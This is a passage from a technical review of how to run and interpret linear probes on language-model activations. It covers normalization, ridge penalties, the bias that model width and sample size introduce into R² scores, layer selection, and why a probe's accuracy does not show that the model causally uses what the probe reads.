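| CivilComments (toxicity) | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 75.4% | 74.5% | 51.1% |

Even here, the largest difference is 0.9 points. For labels like these, the choice between raw and unit-length vectors hardly matters.

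Normalization may matter more for a continuous quantity such as a count. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a minimal model that counts the spaces in a text. In one version, the activations are $A + nC$, where $n$ is the count and $A$ and $C$ are fixed vectors, so a linear probe can recover the count exactly. Normalization moves these points onto an arc. If $A$ and $C$ are at right angles and $C$ is 1% as long as $A$, a probe along $C$ that is accurate for small counts gives 45 for a count of 50 and 71 for a count of 100. A probe fitted to the whole range would do better, but the paper proves that no linear readout of the normalized vectors is exact.

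### Differences that rescaling does not remove

Models also differ in anisotropy, the tendency of activation vectors to point in similar directions. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) measured it in 12 models as the average cosine similarity between the activations for 20 unrelated sentences. It ranged from 0.491 in a Mistral model to 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3-1B, where the activations for all the sentences point in nearly the same direction.

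Jeong tested whether models arrange 21 emotions in the same way. He computed the similarity between every pair of emotion vectors in each model, then correlated the resulting tables between models. Among instruction-tuned models from the five families other than Gemma, the correlations were 0.74 to 0.92. The Gemma base model's correlations were only 0.17 to 0.25, and its correlation with its own instruction-tuned version was 0.19.

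Jeong points out that the natural correction, subtracting an anisotropy-based baseline from each model's table and dividing by the table's spread, can't change the result, because a correlation is the same after any such rescaling. A correction would have to change the activations before anyone computes the similarities, for example by removing their dominant directions. Jeong recommends reporting the raw correlations with each model's anisotropy, and treating correlations as unreliable when the anisotropy is above 0.95. That threshold is based on a single family of models. The Gemma base model was also numerically unstable from about layer 12 onward, so low precision may explain part of its extreme value.

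Uneven variances also cause problems for probes. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing which layers to use for a new task. They note that unpenalized probes are unstable when a few directions have most of the variance, and that a ridge penalty stabilizes the probes and makes their scores "comparable across layers and models".

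Rescaling whole layers to the same total variance does not ensure that a fixed ridge penalty restricts the probe equally in each layer. The sum of the shrinkage factors measures how many directions the probe can effectively use. With a penalty of 1, a layer with ten components that each have $n\lambda = 1$ gives the probe 5 effective directions. A layer with the same total variance, but with $n\lambda = 9.1$ for one component and 0.1 for each of the other nine, gives it only 1.7. The probe is stable in both layers but much more restricted in the second.

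### What to standardize, tune and report

For decoding scores, tuning the penalty at each layer matters more than standardizing. Gurnee and Tegmark chose their penalties by cross-validation, so growth in the activations probably doesn't explain why their scores rose through the first half of the network. *RAPTOR* (2026) does both for logistic probes. It standardizes using means and standard deviations from the training examples only, so that no information leaks from the test set, and then tunes the penalty for every combination of model, layer and concept. Standardizing first keeps a few high-variance activations from dominating the tuning.

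Researchers disagree about whether to tune the probe's penalty separately for each checkpoint. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) describes choosing among ten penalties, from 0.000001 to 1,000, for each training run and checkpoint, so that the probe can adapt to each representation. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses a penalty of 100 throughout its main analysis, to keep checkpoint-specific tuning from affecting the comparison. That concern is legitimate if the tuning uses the test data, but a fixed penalty can shrink the coefficients by different amounts at different checkpoints. Cross-validation on separate data avoids both problems. The second study uses it in a sensitivity check, with penalties from 0.1 to 1,000.

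The range of candidate penalties has to suit every layer. Shaffy and colleagues probed Qwen3-4B for counts at 37 points in the network and defined each penalty as a multiple of the largest variance along any principal component at that point. This adjusts for overall scale, but a single dominant direction can inflate the penalty for all the other components. At a multiple of 0.01, a component with a variance of 1 has a shrinkage factor of 0.91 if the largest variance is 10, but 0.01 if the largest is 10,000. They tried 34 multiples, from 0 to 10,000, so their probes could use a smaller multiple where one direction dominated. If the best penalty at some layer is the smallest nonzero candidate or the largest, the researcher should extend the range.

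Another check is whether the conclusion holds at every penalty. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a sudden rise in probe accuracy between layers 8 and 9 of TabPFNv2, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The researchers refitted the probes on 45 datasets at five penalty strengths spanning a 10,000-fold range. The rise was between 0.29 and 0.32 every time, so it doesn't depend on the penalty.

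Papers should state how the researchers standardized the activations, which penalty they used at each layer, and whether the penalty is added to the sum of the squared errors or to their average. Emneby and colleagues use the sum and Shaffy and colleagues use the average, so a penalty of 10,000 on 8,000 examples in the first study corresponds to 1.25 in the second. For reconstruction, papers should report the score on the original scale first, with PC1's share of the variance beside it. A standardized score can be a useful addition for readers who care about every activation equally, as long as the paper makes clear that it measures a different kind of error.

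## Probes on models of different width and samples of different size

A probe on the smallest GPT-2 model reads 768 activations per token, and a probe on the smallest Llama-2 model reads 4,096. Even if both probes predict the latitudes of the same places, this difference in width can affect their scores. Extra activations make it easier to fit the training examples by accident and harder to predict new ones, so a wider model can look better or worse than it should, depending on whether researchers score the probe on training examples or new ones.

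### What a probe scores on noise

Suppose a researcher shuffles the latitudes of $n$ places at random, so that the activations contain no information about them. An unpenalized probe with $p$ activations will still fit part of the shuffled list. Once the mean is subtracted, the latitudes can vary in $n - 1$ dimensions, and the probe's possible predictions fill $p$ of them. Shuffling favors no direction, so each dimension holds an average of $1/(n-1)$ of the total variation, and the probe captures $p$ of these shares:

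$$\mathbb{E}[R^2_{\text{train}}] = \frac{p}{n-1}.$$

With 5,000 places, this is 768/4,999 = 0.15 for the narrow model and 4,096/4,999 = 0.82 for the wide one. With 4,097 places, the wide probe would fit the noise perfectly.

The same thing happens when the activations do contain information. The true R² is the score of the best possible linear probe, fitted on unlimited data. On its training data, a probe fits that share of the variance plus about $p/(n-1)$ of the rest. If the true R² is 0.60 in both models, the training scores are about 0.66 and 0.93.

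### The reverse bias on new data

On new places, the weights that fitted accidents in the training data only add error. Tipton derives the expected score when an analyst leaves out one example at a time, fits an unpenalized model to the others and predicts the missing one. If no example has an unusually strong influence on the fit, the formula is approximately

$$R^2_{\text{new}} \approx 1 - (1 - R^2_{\text{true}})\,\frac{n}{n-p-1}.$$

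The last fraction is the factor by which estimating the weights inflates the error. With 5,000 places, it is 1.18 for the narrow model and 5.54 for the wide one. A true R² of 0.60 therefore becomes 0.53 in the narrow model and −1.21 in the wide one, although their activations are equally informative. A probe needs a true R² of 0.82 on the wide model, and 0.15 on the narrow one, to predict as well as guessing the average.

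Models of the same width can also get different scores, because some examples influence the fit more than others. Tipton measures this with an efficiency factor, which is 1 when all examples have equal influence and lower when a few are far from the rest. In the data on phone use and sociability, where most of the measurements were heavily skewed, the factor was 0.18. A factor of 0.5 would lower the narrow model's score from 0.53 to 0.45. Massive activations are an extreme kind of skew, so they could have a similar effect.

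### Correcting for width

Adjusted R² removes the expected gain from fitting noise:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2_{\text{train}})\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}.$$

Adjusted R² corrects the training scores of 0.66 and 0.93 to 0.60 for both models. But it estimates what the best linear probe could achieve, not how well the fitted probe predicts new places. Leach and Henson (2007), in *The Use and Impact of Adjusted R2 Effects in Published Regression Research*, distinguish between formulas for these two purposes. One published regression they rechecked had 24 observations, three predictors and an R² of 0.29. The usual adjustment gives 0.18, while a formula for future samples gives 0.01. Adjusted R² also requires more examples than activations, and this version doesn't suit ridge probes, because the penalty stops them from using all $p$ activations freely.

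Scoring a probe on held-out names measures how well it predicts, but it puts wider models at a disadvantage because their extra activations make overfitting easier. Overfitting is therefore unlikely to explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's largest Llama-2 model scored higher than their smallest.

Tuning the ridge penalty considerably reduces the wide model's disadvantage. If the activations are uncorrelated, have equal variances and each contribute a little information about latitude, the best penalty raises the expected scores to about 0.54 for the narrow model and 0.31 for the wide one. Ridge does better when the information lies in a few high-variance directions, so the remaining gap depends on how much of each model's information about latitude lies in such directions.

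Another option is to project both models' activations onto the same number of principal components. With 100 components and 5,000 places, both probes would score about 0.59 if the components keep all the information about latitude. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), probes on 100 components performed almost the same as probes on the full activations. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses 64 components, partly to make comparisons between probes consistent. But the birth-year probe of Emneby and colleagues relied on a direction with a tiny fraction of the largest component's variance, and a projection could easily discard such a direction in one model and keep it in another.

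The best number of components also depends on the amount of labeled data. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) analyze a model in which an unlabeled dataset determines the components and a labeled one trains the probe. Keeping too few components loses information, while keeping too many adds estimation error. Strong compression works best when unlabeled data are plentiful and labels are scarce. Reducing two models to the same number of components gives their probes the same number of inputs, but that number may therefore suit one model better than the other.

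Width also matters in encoding probes, where the inputs are the named features. When Shen and colleagues compressed their word-meaning features to 25 dimensions, the size of their acoustic group, the features kept about 57% of their original contribution to the variance explained. With 10 dimensions, they kept about 29%.

A learning curve shows how much of a gap comes from the sample size. The researcher refits the probes on larger and larger training sets and plots the held-out scores. The expected scores without a penalty are:

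| Training examples | Narrow, true R² 0.60 | Wide, true R² 0.60 | Wide, true R² 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.53 | −1.21 | −0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 20,000 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 40,000 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 80,000 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The wide model in the last column contains more information than the narrow one, but it scores lower until the probe has between 10,000 and 20,000 names. A study with only 10,000 names would therefore rank the two models correctly by how much a probe can learn from that many names, but incorrectly by how much a linear probe could ever recover. If both learning curves are still rising when the names run out, they can't show how much a linear probe could ever recover from either model.

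### Layers and modules of one model

Layers of one model have the same width, and researchers normally fit their probes on the same examples. So without a penalty, the unexplained variance grows by roughly the same factor at every layer, and the layers keep their order. In the wide model with 5,000 examples, layers with true scores of 0.60 and 0.70 would score −1.21 and −0.66. The better layer still scores higher, but the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.55. The order could change if extreme activations make some layers harder to fit, or if a penalty works better at some layers than at others.

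Width is also a problem within one model when researchers compare parts of a layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on activations from eight places inside each layer. In image models, the activations inside the feedforward block were best for 65% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. These activations are generally wider than the layer's output, so a probe has more functions of the image to combine, and their advantage may come partly from this extra width. In eight of the nine language models, the best place was the normalized copy of the activations that enters the feedforward block. That copy is as wide as the layer's output, so width can't explain its advantage.

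### Reporting the best layer

Many papers report each model's best layer, which favors models with more layers. Suppose that every layer of two models has the same true score, and that each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the highest of 12 scores will be about 0.033 too high and the highest of 80 about 0.049, so the deeper model will seem better by about 0.016. The real bias is usually smaller, because neighboring layers tend to make errors on the same names, but it can matter when the held-out set is small.

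Choosing the layer on separate held-out names removes this bias, as it does within a single model. A deeper model may still have a real advantage, because it has more chances to contain a good layer.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found the same bias in studies of whether different networks represent things alike. These studies often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest similarity, which tends to rise by chance as the number of pairs grows. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 80-layer networks have 6,400. Width also inflates many similarity measures, because the similarity expected by chance grows with the number of activations per example. Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the examples in one network, recalculated the highest similarity each time and used the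 results to set a new zero point. After this correction, most of the evidence that larger networks converge on the same overall geometry disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which examples are close neighbors.

Shuffling a probe's targets would show how well the best of 80 layers scores on noise. It wouldn't correct for choosing the best of several layers that all contain real information, so probing studies still need separate data to choose the layer.

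Odonnat and colleagues picked the best places by test accuracy, so they describe the resulting gains as upper bounds. For language models, they also tried a fixed rule of reading the normalized copy 60% of the way through the network. This achieved 86% of the gain from the best place, without a search. But they chose 60% after seeing where the same nine models did best, so testing the rule on new models would be fairer.

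### Matching depth and tokens

Layer 10 is near the end of a 12-layer model and near the start of an 80-layer one, so researchers often compare layers by relative depth. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used percentages of depth to compare Pythia, BERT and Mamba, which have quite different architectures. On 32 text tasks, some intermediate layer, often one around the middle, nearly always beat the last one.

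However, the same percentage depth may not correspond to the same stage of processing in different models. Skean and colleagues found that Pythia compresses its representations strongly in the middle layers, while BERT and Mamba change more evenly. Odonnat and colleagues found the best depth at around 70% for Qwen3 models and close to 50% for Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Probing all of them at 60% misses the peak in each family, by different amounts. On the ordinary layer output, 60% depth beat the final layer in eight of the nine models, but was 1.1 percentage points worse in the smallest Llama 3. Plotting each model's scores across all depths is safer than comparing models at a single matched depth.

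Models also divide text into tokens differently. One might treat "Springfield" as a single token, and another might split it into "Spring" and "field". Activations at the name's last token can depend on the whole name in both models, but the second model has to combine the pieces first. Its scores might rise a few layers later for that reason alone.

Odonnat and colleagues average the activations over all text tokens, excluding special tokens such as those that mark the start of a text. This applies the same rule to every model, but the models still split text differently. If a model that reads from left to right splits "Springfield" into "Spring" and "field", its activations at "Spring" can't reflect "field", and the average mixes them with activations computed from the whole name. Repeating the comparison on names that both models keep whole is a useful check, although these will mostly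 be common names. If the target has a value for each token, as the model's loss does, models that split text differently also have different samples.

### Transformers against recurrent networks

The random-walk study *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* avoids several of these problems. It compares 36 transformers with 60 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a running summary. The transformers have 32 to 256 activations per position, and the recurrent networks have 16 to 256. Both architectures read each step of a walk as one token, and almost all the networks predict the next step about as well as possible.

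The study compares architectures using held-out R² from 10-fold cross-validation, which it calls "the unbiased measure of alignment". It uses training scores only to describe individual representations. Held-out scores matter here because some of the probes are fitted to one average activation vector for each combination of place and time, and walks of one to seven steps on an open grid have only 203 combinations. With that many samples, a probe with 128 activations would have an expected training R² of 128/202 = 0.63 on noise, and one with 256 could fit any target exactly.

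Just after the first attention step, the held-out scores for recovering the average displacement along each axis and the logarithm of the step count were 0.84 to 0.99 across the 36 transformers. For walks that must return to their starting point, the scores average as follows:

| Activations per position | Number of transformers | Average held-out R² |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 0.96 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.99 |
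| 128 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 256 | 2 | 0.94 |

The decline after 64 could mean that wider transformers represent the walk slightly less clearly. But overfitting would also produce this decline with so few combinations, and the table is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Probes recovered the same three numbers almost perfectly from recurrent networks of moderate size. But predicting the activations from the three numbers gives an R² of only 0.48 to 0.79 for the recurrent networks, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 for the transformers just after attention. Width gives neither architecture an advantage, because these probes all have exactly three inputs and would score only 3/202 = 0.015 on noise. For the same reason, it hardly matters that the transformer scores come from training data and the recurrent scores from held-out data.

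The gap is therefore good evidence that the three numbers explain a larger share of the variance in the transformers at that point, but not that the recurrent networks contain less information about the walk. The choice of stage also favors the transformers somewhat, because the study highlights the one where the three numbers are clearest.

### Choosing a layer without a full sweep

Training a probe at every layer takes a lot of computation, and researchers need extra data to report the best one without bias. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, tested a way to choose the layer without training any probes. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer and translates activations into probabilities for words. Their measure, loudness, is the logarithm of the total probability that the lens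 gives to a list of relevant words. For the direction of movement, the list included words such as "left" and "up".

They applied it to GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B while the models reasoned about how to cross a maze. Probes then predicted which of four moves the model would choose if it had to answer at that point. The scores are balanced accuracy, for which chance is 0.25:

| Model | Loudest layer | Linear probe there | Best layer for a linear probe | Linear probe there |
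|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 0.800 | 17 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 27 | 0.506 | 19 and 27 | 0.506 |

The loudest layer did well in both models, but Dimofte and colleagues conclude that it isn't clearly better than a middle layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, linear probes at layers 11 to 20 all scored between 0.795 and 0.818, so there was little to gain from a better choice. The researchers point out that layer 17's lead is larger than the variation between training runs. But those runs all used the same data split, and layer 17 was picked as the best of 20 layers on the same examples used to score it, so its lead might shrink on new mazes. The loudest layer is chosen without labels, so its score doesn't have this bias.

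The choice of token mattered more. Probes on the loudest tokens beat probes on random tokens at every layer, by 0.12 to 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B and by up to 0.25 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Accuracy still rose with loudness after the researchers excluded direction words and the tokens next to them. A comparison of two architectures could therefore be badly misleading if the probes read less informative tokens in one of them, even if the layers are carefully matched.

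This evidence comes from one kind of maze and one successful signal. Probes for the contents of the maze's squares performed too poorly to test the method. Loudness values can't be compared directly between the two models because their word lists differ, with 446 entries for GPT-OSS-20B and 643 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

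## What a higher score at one layer shows about the model

Suppose that linear probes predict latitude with an R² of 0.60 at layer 5 of a language model and 0.80 at layer 20, on the same held-out names and with a gap well outside sampling error. The probe at layer 20 then has half the squared error. Researchers often go on to draw one of four stronger conclusions:

- Layer 20 contains more information about latitude.
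- A linear formula can read latitude more easily at layer 20.
- The layers in between compute latitude.
- The model uses the latitude at layer 20 when it answers questions.

Only the conclusion about linear formulas follows from the scores. The claim that layer 20 contains more information is usually false, and testing the other two claims requires different experiments.

### Why later layers can't add information

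Processing a signal can't add information about anything outside it. This is the data-processing inequality. For an input $X$, a target $T$ and any function $f$,

$$\mathrm{MI}(f(X); T) \le \mathrm{MI}(X; T),$$

where MI is mutual information. A network computes layer 20 from layer 5, so a predictor that reads layer 5 could run the next 15 layers itself and then copy the best predictor at layer 20. If $H^{(\ell)}$ stands for the activations at all positions of layer $\ell$, then

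$$\mathrm{MI}(H^{(20)}; T) \le \mathrm{MI}(H^{(5)}; T) \le \mathrm{MI}(\text{text}; T).$$

The same argument works for squared error, so the best R² any predictor could reach from a whole layer can't rise with depth.

This holds even though the name "Nairobi" contains no latitude and the model must supply it from its training. The model's weights are the same for every name, so they are part of the function $f$. A large enough lookup table could also supply the latitude.

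*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early paper on probes, notes that a network never adds information as it runs, yet linear classifiers work better on its deeper layers. Both can be true because a linear classifier can use only some of the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, compare this to decryption. An encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, but a reader can do almost nothing with it. They therefore define information relative to a class of predictors. For linear probes, this is the predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues discuss. It rises with R² when the target stays the same, so the step from 0.60 to 0.80 is a gain in linearly usable information, even though the total information hasn't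 grown.

### What a single position can gain

The inequality applies to all positions together, but most probes read only one, often the last token. Attention computes a position's new activations partly from earlier positions, so a position can gain information that was already present at earlier ones.

Suppose two tokens carry independent numbers $a$ and $b$ with equal variance, and the target is $a + b$. Before attention, the last position has only $b$, so no predictor that reads only that position can exceed an R² of 0.5. After attention copies $a$ there, a linear probe on that position can score 1. A probe on both positions can score 1 even before attention.

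Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, report a curve that must partly reflect such copying. They gave 750 questions of three kinds to Qwen3-14B and trained a probe at each layer to identify the kind from the last token of the prompt. Every prompt ended with the same words, so the last token's embedding was the same for all 750 questions, and no probe on that embedding could have beaten chance. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. The information that distinguished the three kinds was in earlier tokens, so the model had to copy it to the last position before a probe there could use it.

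In principle, a little attention is enough to carry all the information in a text to its last token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different texts almost surely give different activations at the last token. The proof assumes smooth components, random starting weights and training by gradient descent. They also compared 100,000 texts in several models and found no two with the same last-token activations at any layer. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, shows that at each layer, either some pair of texts has the same last-token activations whatever the weights are, or no pair does for almost all weights. The embedding layer is an example of the first case, since two texts of the same length that end in the same token have the same last embedding.

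If the text determines the target, the last position has all the information about the target from a very early layer onward. Strictly speaking, layer 20 therefore can't contain more information about latitude than layer 5.

But much of that information may be hard to recover in practice. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest texts that Nikolaou and colleagues found were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. Von Strauss attributes such growth to the activation vectors getting longer. In von Strauss's tests, rounding the activations to 4 bits made them identical for a few texts. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers a text exactly from one layer, but it needs the activations at every position. They leave to future work an efficient method that uses only the last position.

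### Transport, reformatting and computation

Transport, reformatting and computation can each raise a linear score at the last position. In transport, attention brings the answer from another position. In reformatting, a layer rewrites information the position already has, for example by turning an hour of the day from an angle into a plain number. In computation, a layer combines several pieces of information into a new quantity.

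A researcher can tell them apart by fitting more probes at the earlier layer. In the table, $a$ and $b$ are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. In every case, a linear probe at the last position has an R² of 1 at the later layer. The entries are the best R² at the earlier layer.

| Target, and where its ingredients are | Linear, last position | Nonlinear, last position | Linear, all positions | Nonlinear, all positions |
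|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, at an earlier position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $a \times b$, both at the last position | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a \times b$, with $a$ at an earlier position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a linear probe on all positions already succeeds at the earlier layer, moving information between positions is enough to explain the higher score at the later layer. If only nonlinear probes succeed, the model still had to reformat the information or compute something from it. Reformatting and computing aren't sharply distinct, but the size of the probe roughly indicates how much processing remained. A target that a probe with 20 neurons can extract needs less further processing than one that takes 2,000.

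Results from real probes are harder to interpret. A probe that reads ten positions of 4,096 activations each has 40,960 inputs, which makes overfitting much worse. A nonlinear probe can also fail because it has too few training examples, or succeed by doing the computation itself. Gurnee and Tegmark found that nonlinear probes added little for most of their lists. Repeating that comparison at early layers, where the linear scores were low, would show whether the later rise was reformatting.

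Averaging the activations over all positions is a check that takes less compute, because the number of inputs stays the same. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) does this to predict the difficulty of olympiad mathematics problems, defined as the logarithm of the number of tokens Qwen3.5-4B generates when solving them. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.69 for a layer in the first tenth of the network and 0.78 for one between half and three-quarters of the way through. These figures aren't comparable with R² values. Copying information between positions changes an average less than it changes the last position, so it is a less likely explanation for the rise between these layers.

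### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can recover a quantity that does not affect the model's output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find the direction that encodes a feature, removed that direction from the activations and measured the change in the model's performance.

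Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, compared probing with removal in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text. They used 250 navigation problems, which ask whether a list of moves leads back to the start, and 250 Boolean logic problems, all in text. A linear probe told the two kinds apart with an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers.

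They then removed one direction from the activations, the difference between the average embeddings of text tokens and image tokens. Removing it at layer 5 alone lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 percentage points and raised logic accuracy by 5.6. Navigation accuracy fell by about 21 points at layers 6 and 7 and by at most 6 points at layers 0 to 4. In a separate run, removing it at layer 20 had almost no effect.

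The probe's perfect scores can't rank the layers. Accuracy measures only how often the probe picks the right label, so it stops rising once every example is classified correctly, however far apart the classes are. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the task was also too easy, because navigation problems contain words such as "left" and "forward" and logic problems contain words such as "True" and "and".

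Another difference is that the probe predicts the kind of problem, while the intervention removes a direction that separates text from images. When restricted to that direction, the probe scored 1.000 at layer 5 and averaged 0.94 over layers 0 to 6, 0.98 over layers 7 to 15 and 0.68 over later layers. A researcher using these scores would have found the correct half of the network but not layer 5.

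The causal result also needs caution. Navigation problems have two possible answers, but the model's accuracy was 42% before the intervention and about 14% after it. Scores that far below chance suggest that the model often gave no usable answer, so the removal may partly have affected how it answers. General damage is a less likely explanation, because performance on logic didn't drop and no random direction had as large an effect.

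A direction can also strongly affect the model's answers even though a probe along it scores poorly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing a similar direction at layer 8 had a very strong effect on the answers. Yet a probe along that direction distinguished navigation from logic with an accuracy of only 0.54, while probes along random directions averaged 0.83.

Ishraq and colleagues tested the direction that their difficulty probe reads. At layer 15 of Qwen3.5-4B, they shifted the activations of every prompt token by two standard deviations along it, then let the model solve 60 problems. The changes below are in the natural log of the token count, so 0.19 means about 21% more tokens.

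| Push at layer 15 | Change in probe readings, layers 16–32 | Change in actual reasoning length (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Toward "harder" | +0.187 | −0.003 (−0.114 to 0.111) |
| Toward "easier" | −0.186 | −0.004 (−0.122 to 0.113) |
| Random direction | +0.012 | +0.062 (−0.047 to 0.167) |

Difficulty readings from probes at later layers rose or fell, but the model reasoned for just as long. The shift isn't surprising, because a change at one layer carries through to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

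If reasoning length had followed the readings one for one, the two pushes would have differed by 0.26 to 0.37. The measured difference was 0.001, with an interval from −0.099 to 0.111. This rules out an effect of the full size but not one a quarter as large. The test also covered only one model, one layer, one direction and one size of push. The probe needs many directions to read difficulty well, since its rank correlation was 0.45 with only the first principal component of each layer and 0.75 with the first 20. The model might therefore use difficulty through directions that this push barely changed. Ishraq and colleagues note that Sheng and colleagues found a direction that did change reasoning length.

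Comparisons between architectures have the same problem. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models encode relations such as the category an item belongs to. Linear probes recovered the relations in all four, but editing the corresponding directions controlled predictions much better in some models than in others. Two Llama models did fairly well on both measures, while in Qwen3-14B the probes were often reasonably accurate even though the edits had little effect on predictions.

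### When the label matches the dataset

Sahoo and colleagues wanted to know whether Qwen3-14B has separate representations for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means choosing the best explanation). They used one dataset for each kind of reasoning and took 250 questions from each. A probe with 100% accuracy might therefore be detecting the kind of reasoning or only the style of the dataset.

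The researchers used regression to predict the activations from three features: the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted these predictions from the activations and retrained the probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance, and they concluded that the separation was "entirely driven by format confounds".

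That conclusion is too strong, because the method itself produces most of the fall in accuracy. Subtracting what the dataset predicts gives all three groups nearly the same average activations, which leaves little difference for a linear probe to detect. Each dataset corresponds to one kind of reasoning here, so accuracy would have collapsed even if the model represented the three kinds perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may remove genuine signal, and suggest subtracting only the number of options and the response length in future work. When they kept only the two datasets with four answer options, the probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of options can't fully explain its accuracy.

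They also tried to steer the model from one kind of reasoning toward another, on at most 15 questions that it had answered wrongly. Steering in the targeted direction corrected 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, but with so few questions the test could easily have missed a real effect. The perfect probe score is therefore no evidence that the model separates kinds of reasoning, though the follow-up tests don't rule it out.

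Comparing the scores with a baseline computed from the words of the questions would probably have exposed the problem at the start. A better test keeps the format fixed and varies only the quantity of interest. Zhang and colleagues did this by using only navigation problems and probing for whether the final position is ahead of the start or behind it. At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, the probe's accuracy was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for always guessing the more common answer. A score of 0.84 also leaves room for other layers to score higher or lower.

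### What a ranking of layers is good for

Researchers who only want to read a quantity from a model, for example to monitor it for errors, need the layer where the probe is most accurate. For them, it doesn't matter whether the model uses that information.

Researchers who want to know what the model uses can narrow the search with probes. Zhang and colleagues suggest intervening first at layers where a probe along the candidate direction is informative, because probing every layer takes much less compute than intervening at every layer. In Chameleon-7B, this approach would have cut the search from 32 layers to about 16.

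*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives some evidence that probes help with this search. The study used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into features, then removed features related to a probe for truthfulness. Removing the features that best matched the probe's weights changed the model's answer in 6.1% of cases. Choosing features by combining the probe with data on how the features activate raised this to 17.6%. Removing random features changed the answer in about 1% of cases.

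A probe's direction may not control the model's output, even at the layer where the probe is most accurate. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on Minerva-7B best distinguished true premises from false ones at 32% of the network's depth, with an accuracy of 0.77, but its direction didn't control whether the model went on to state the falsehood.

Probes can also count against a hypothesis, and a successful probe is often more informative than a failed one. If a linear probe at a third of the network's depth predicts latitude far better than the spelling of the names does, the model can't be working out locations for the first time in its last few layers. A failed linear probe doesn't rule out a causal role, because the model could use information that only a nonlinear probe can read. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) calls decodability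 "necessary for a causal role, but not sufficient for one", which is too strong if decodability is measured with linear probes.

Emu3, another model that Zhang and colleagues tested, answers only 12% to 18% of the navigation problems correctly. Yet a probe on its activations predicts whether the final position is ahead or behind with an accuracy of 0.90, so Emu3 more likely fails at using that information or stating its answer than at tracking the moves. To be confident of this, a researcher would need to know how well a simple count of words such as "forward" and "backward" predicts the same thing.
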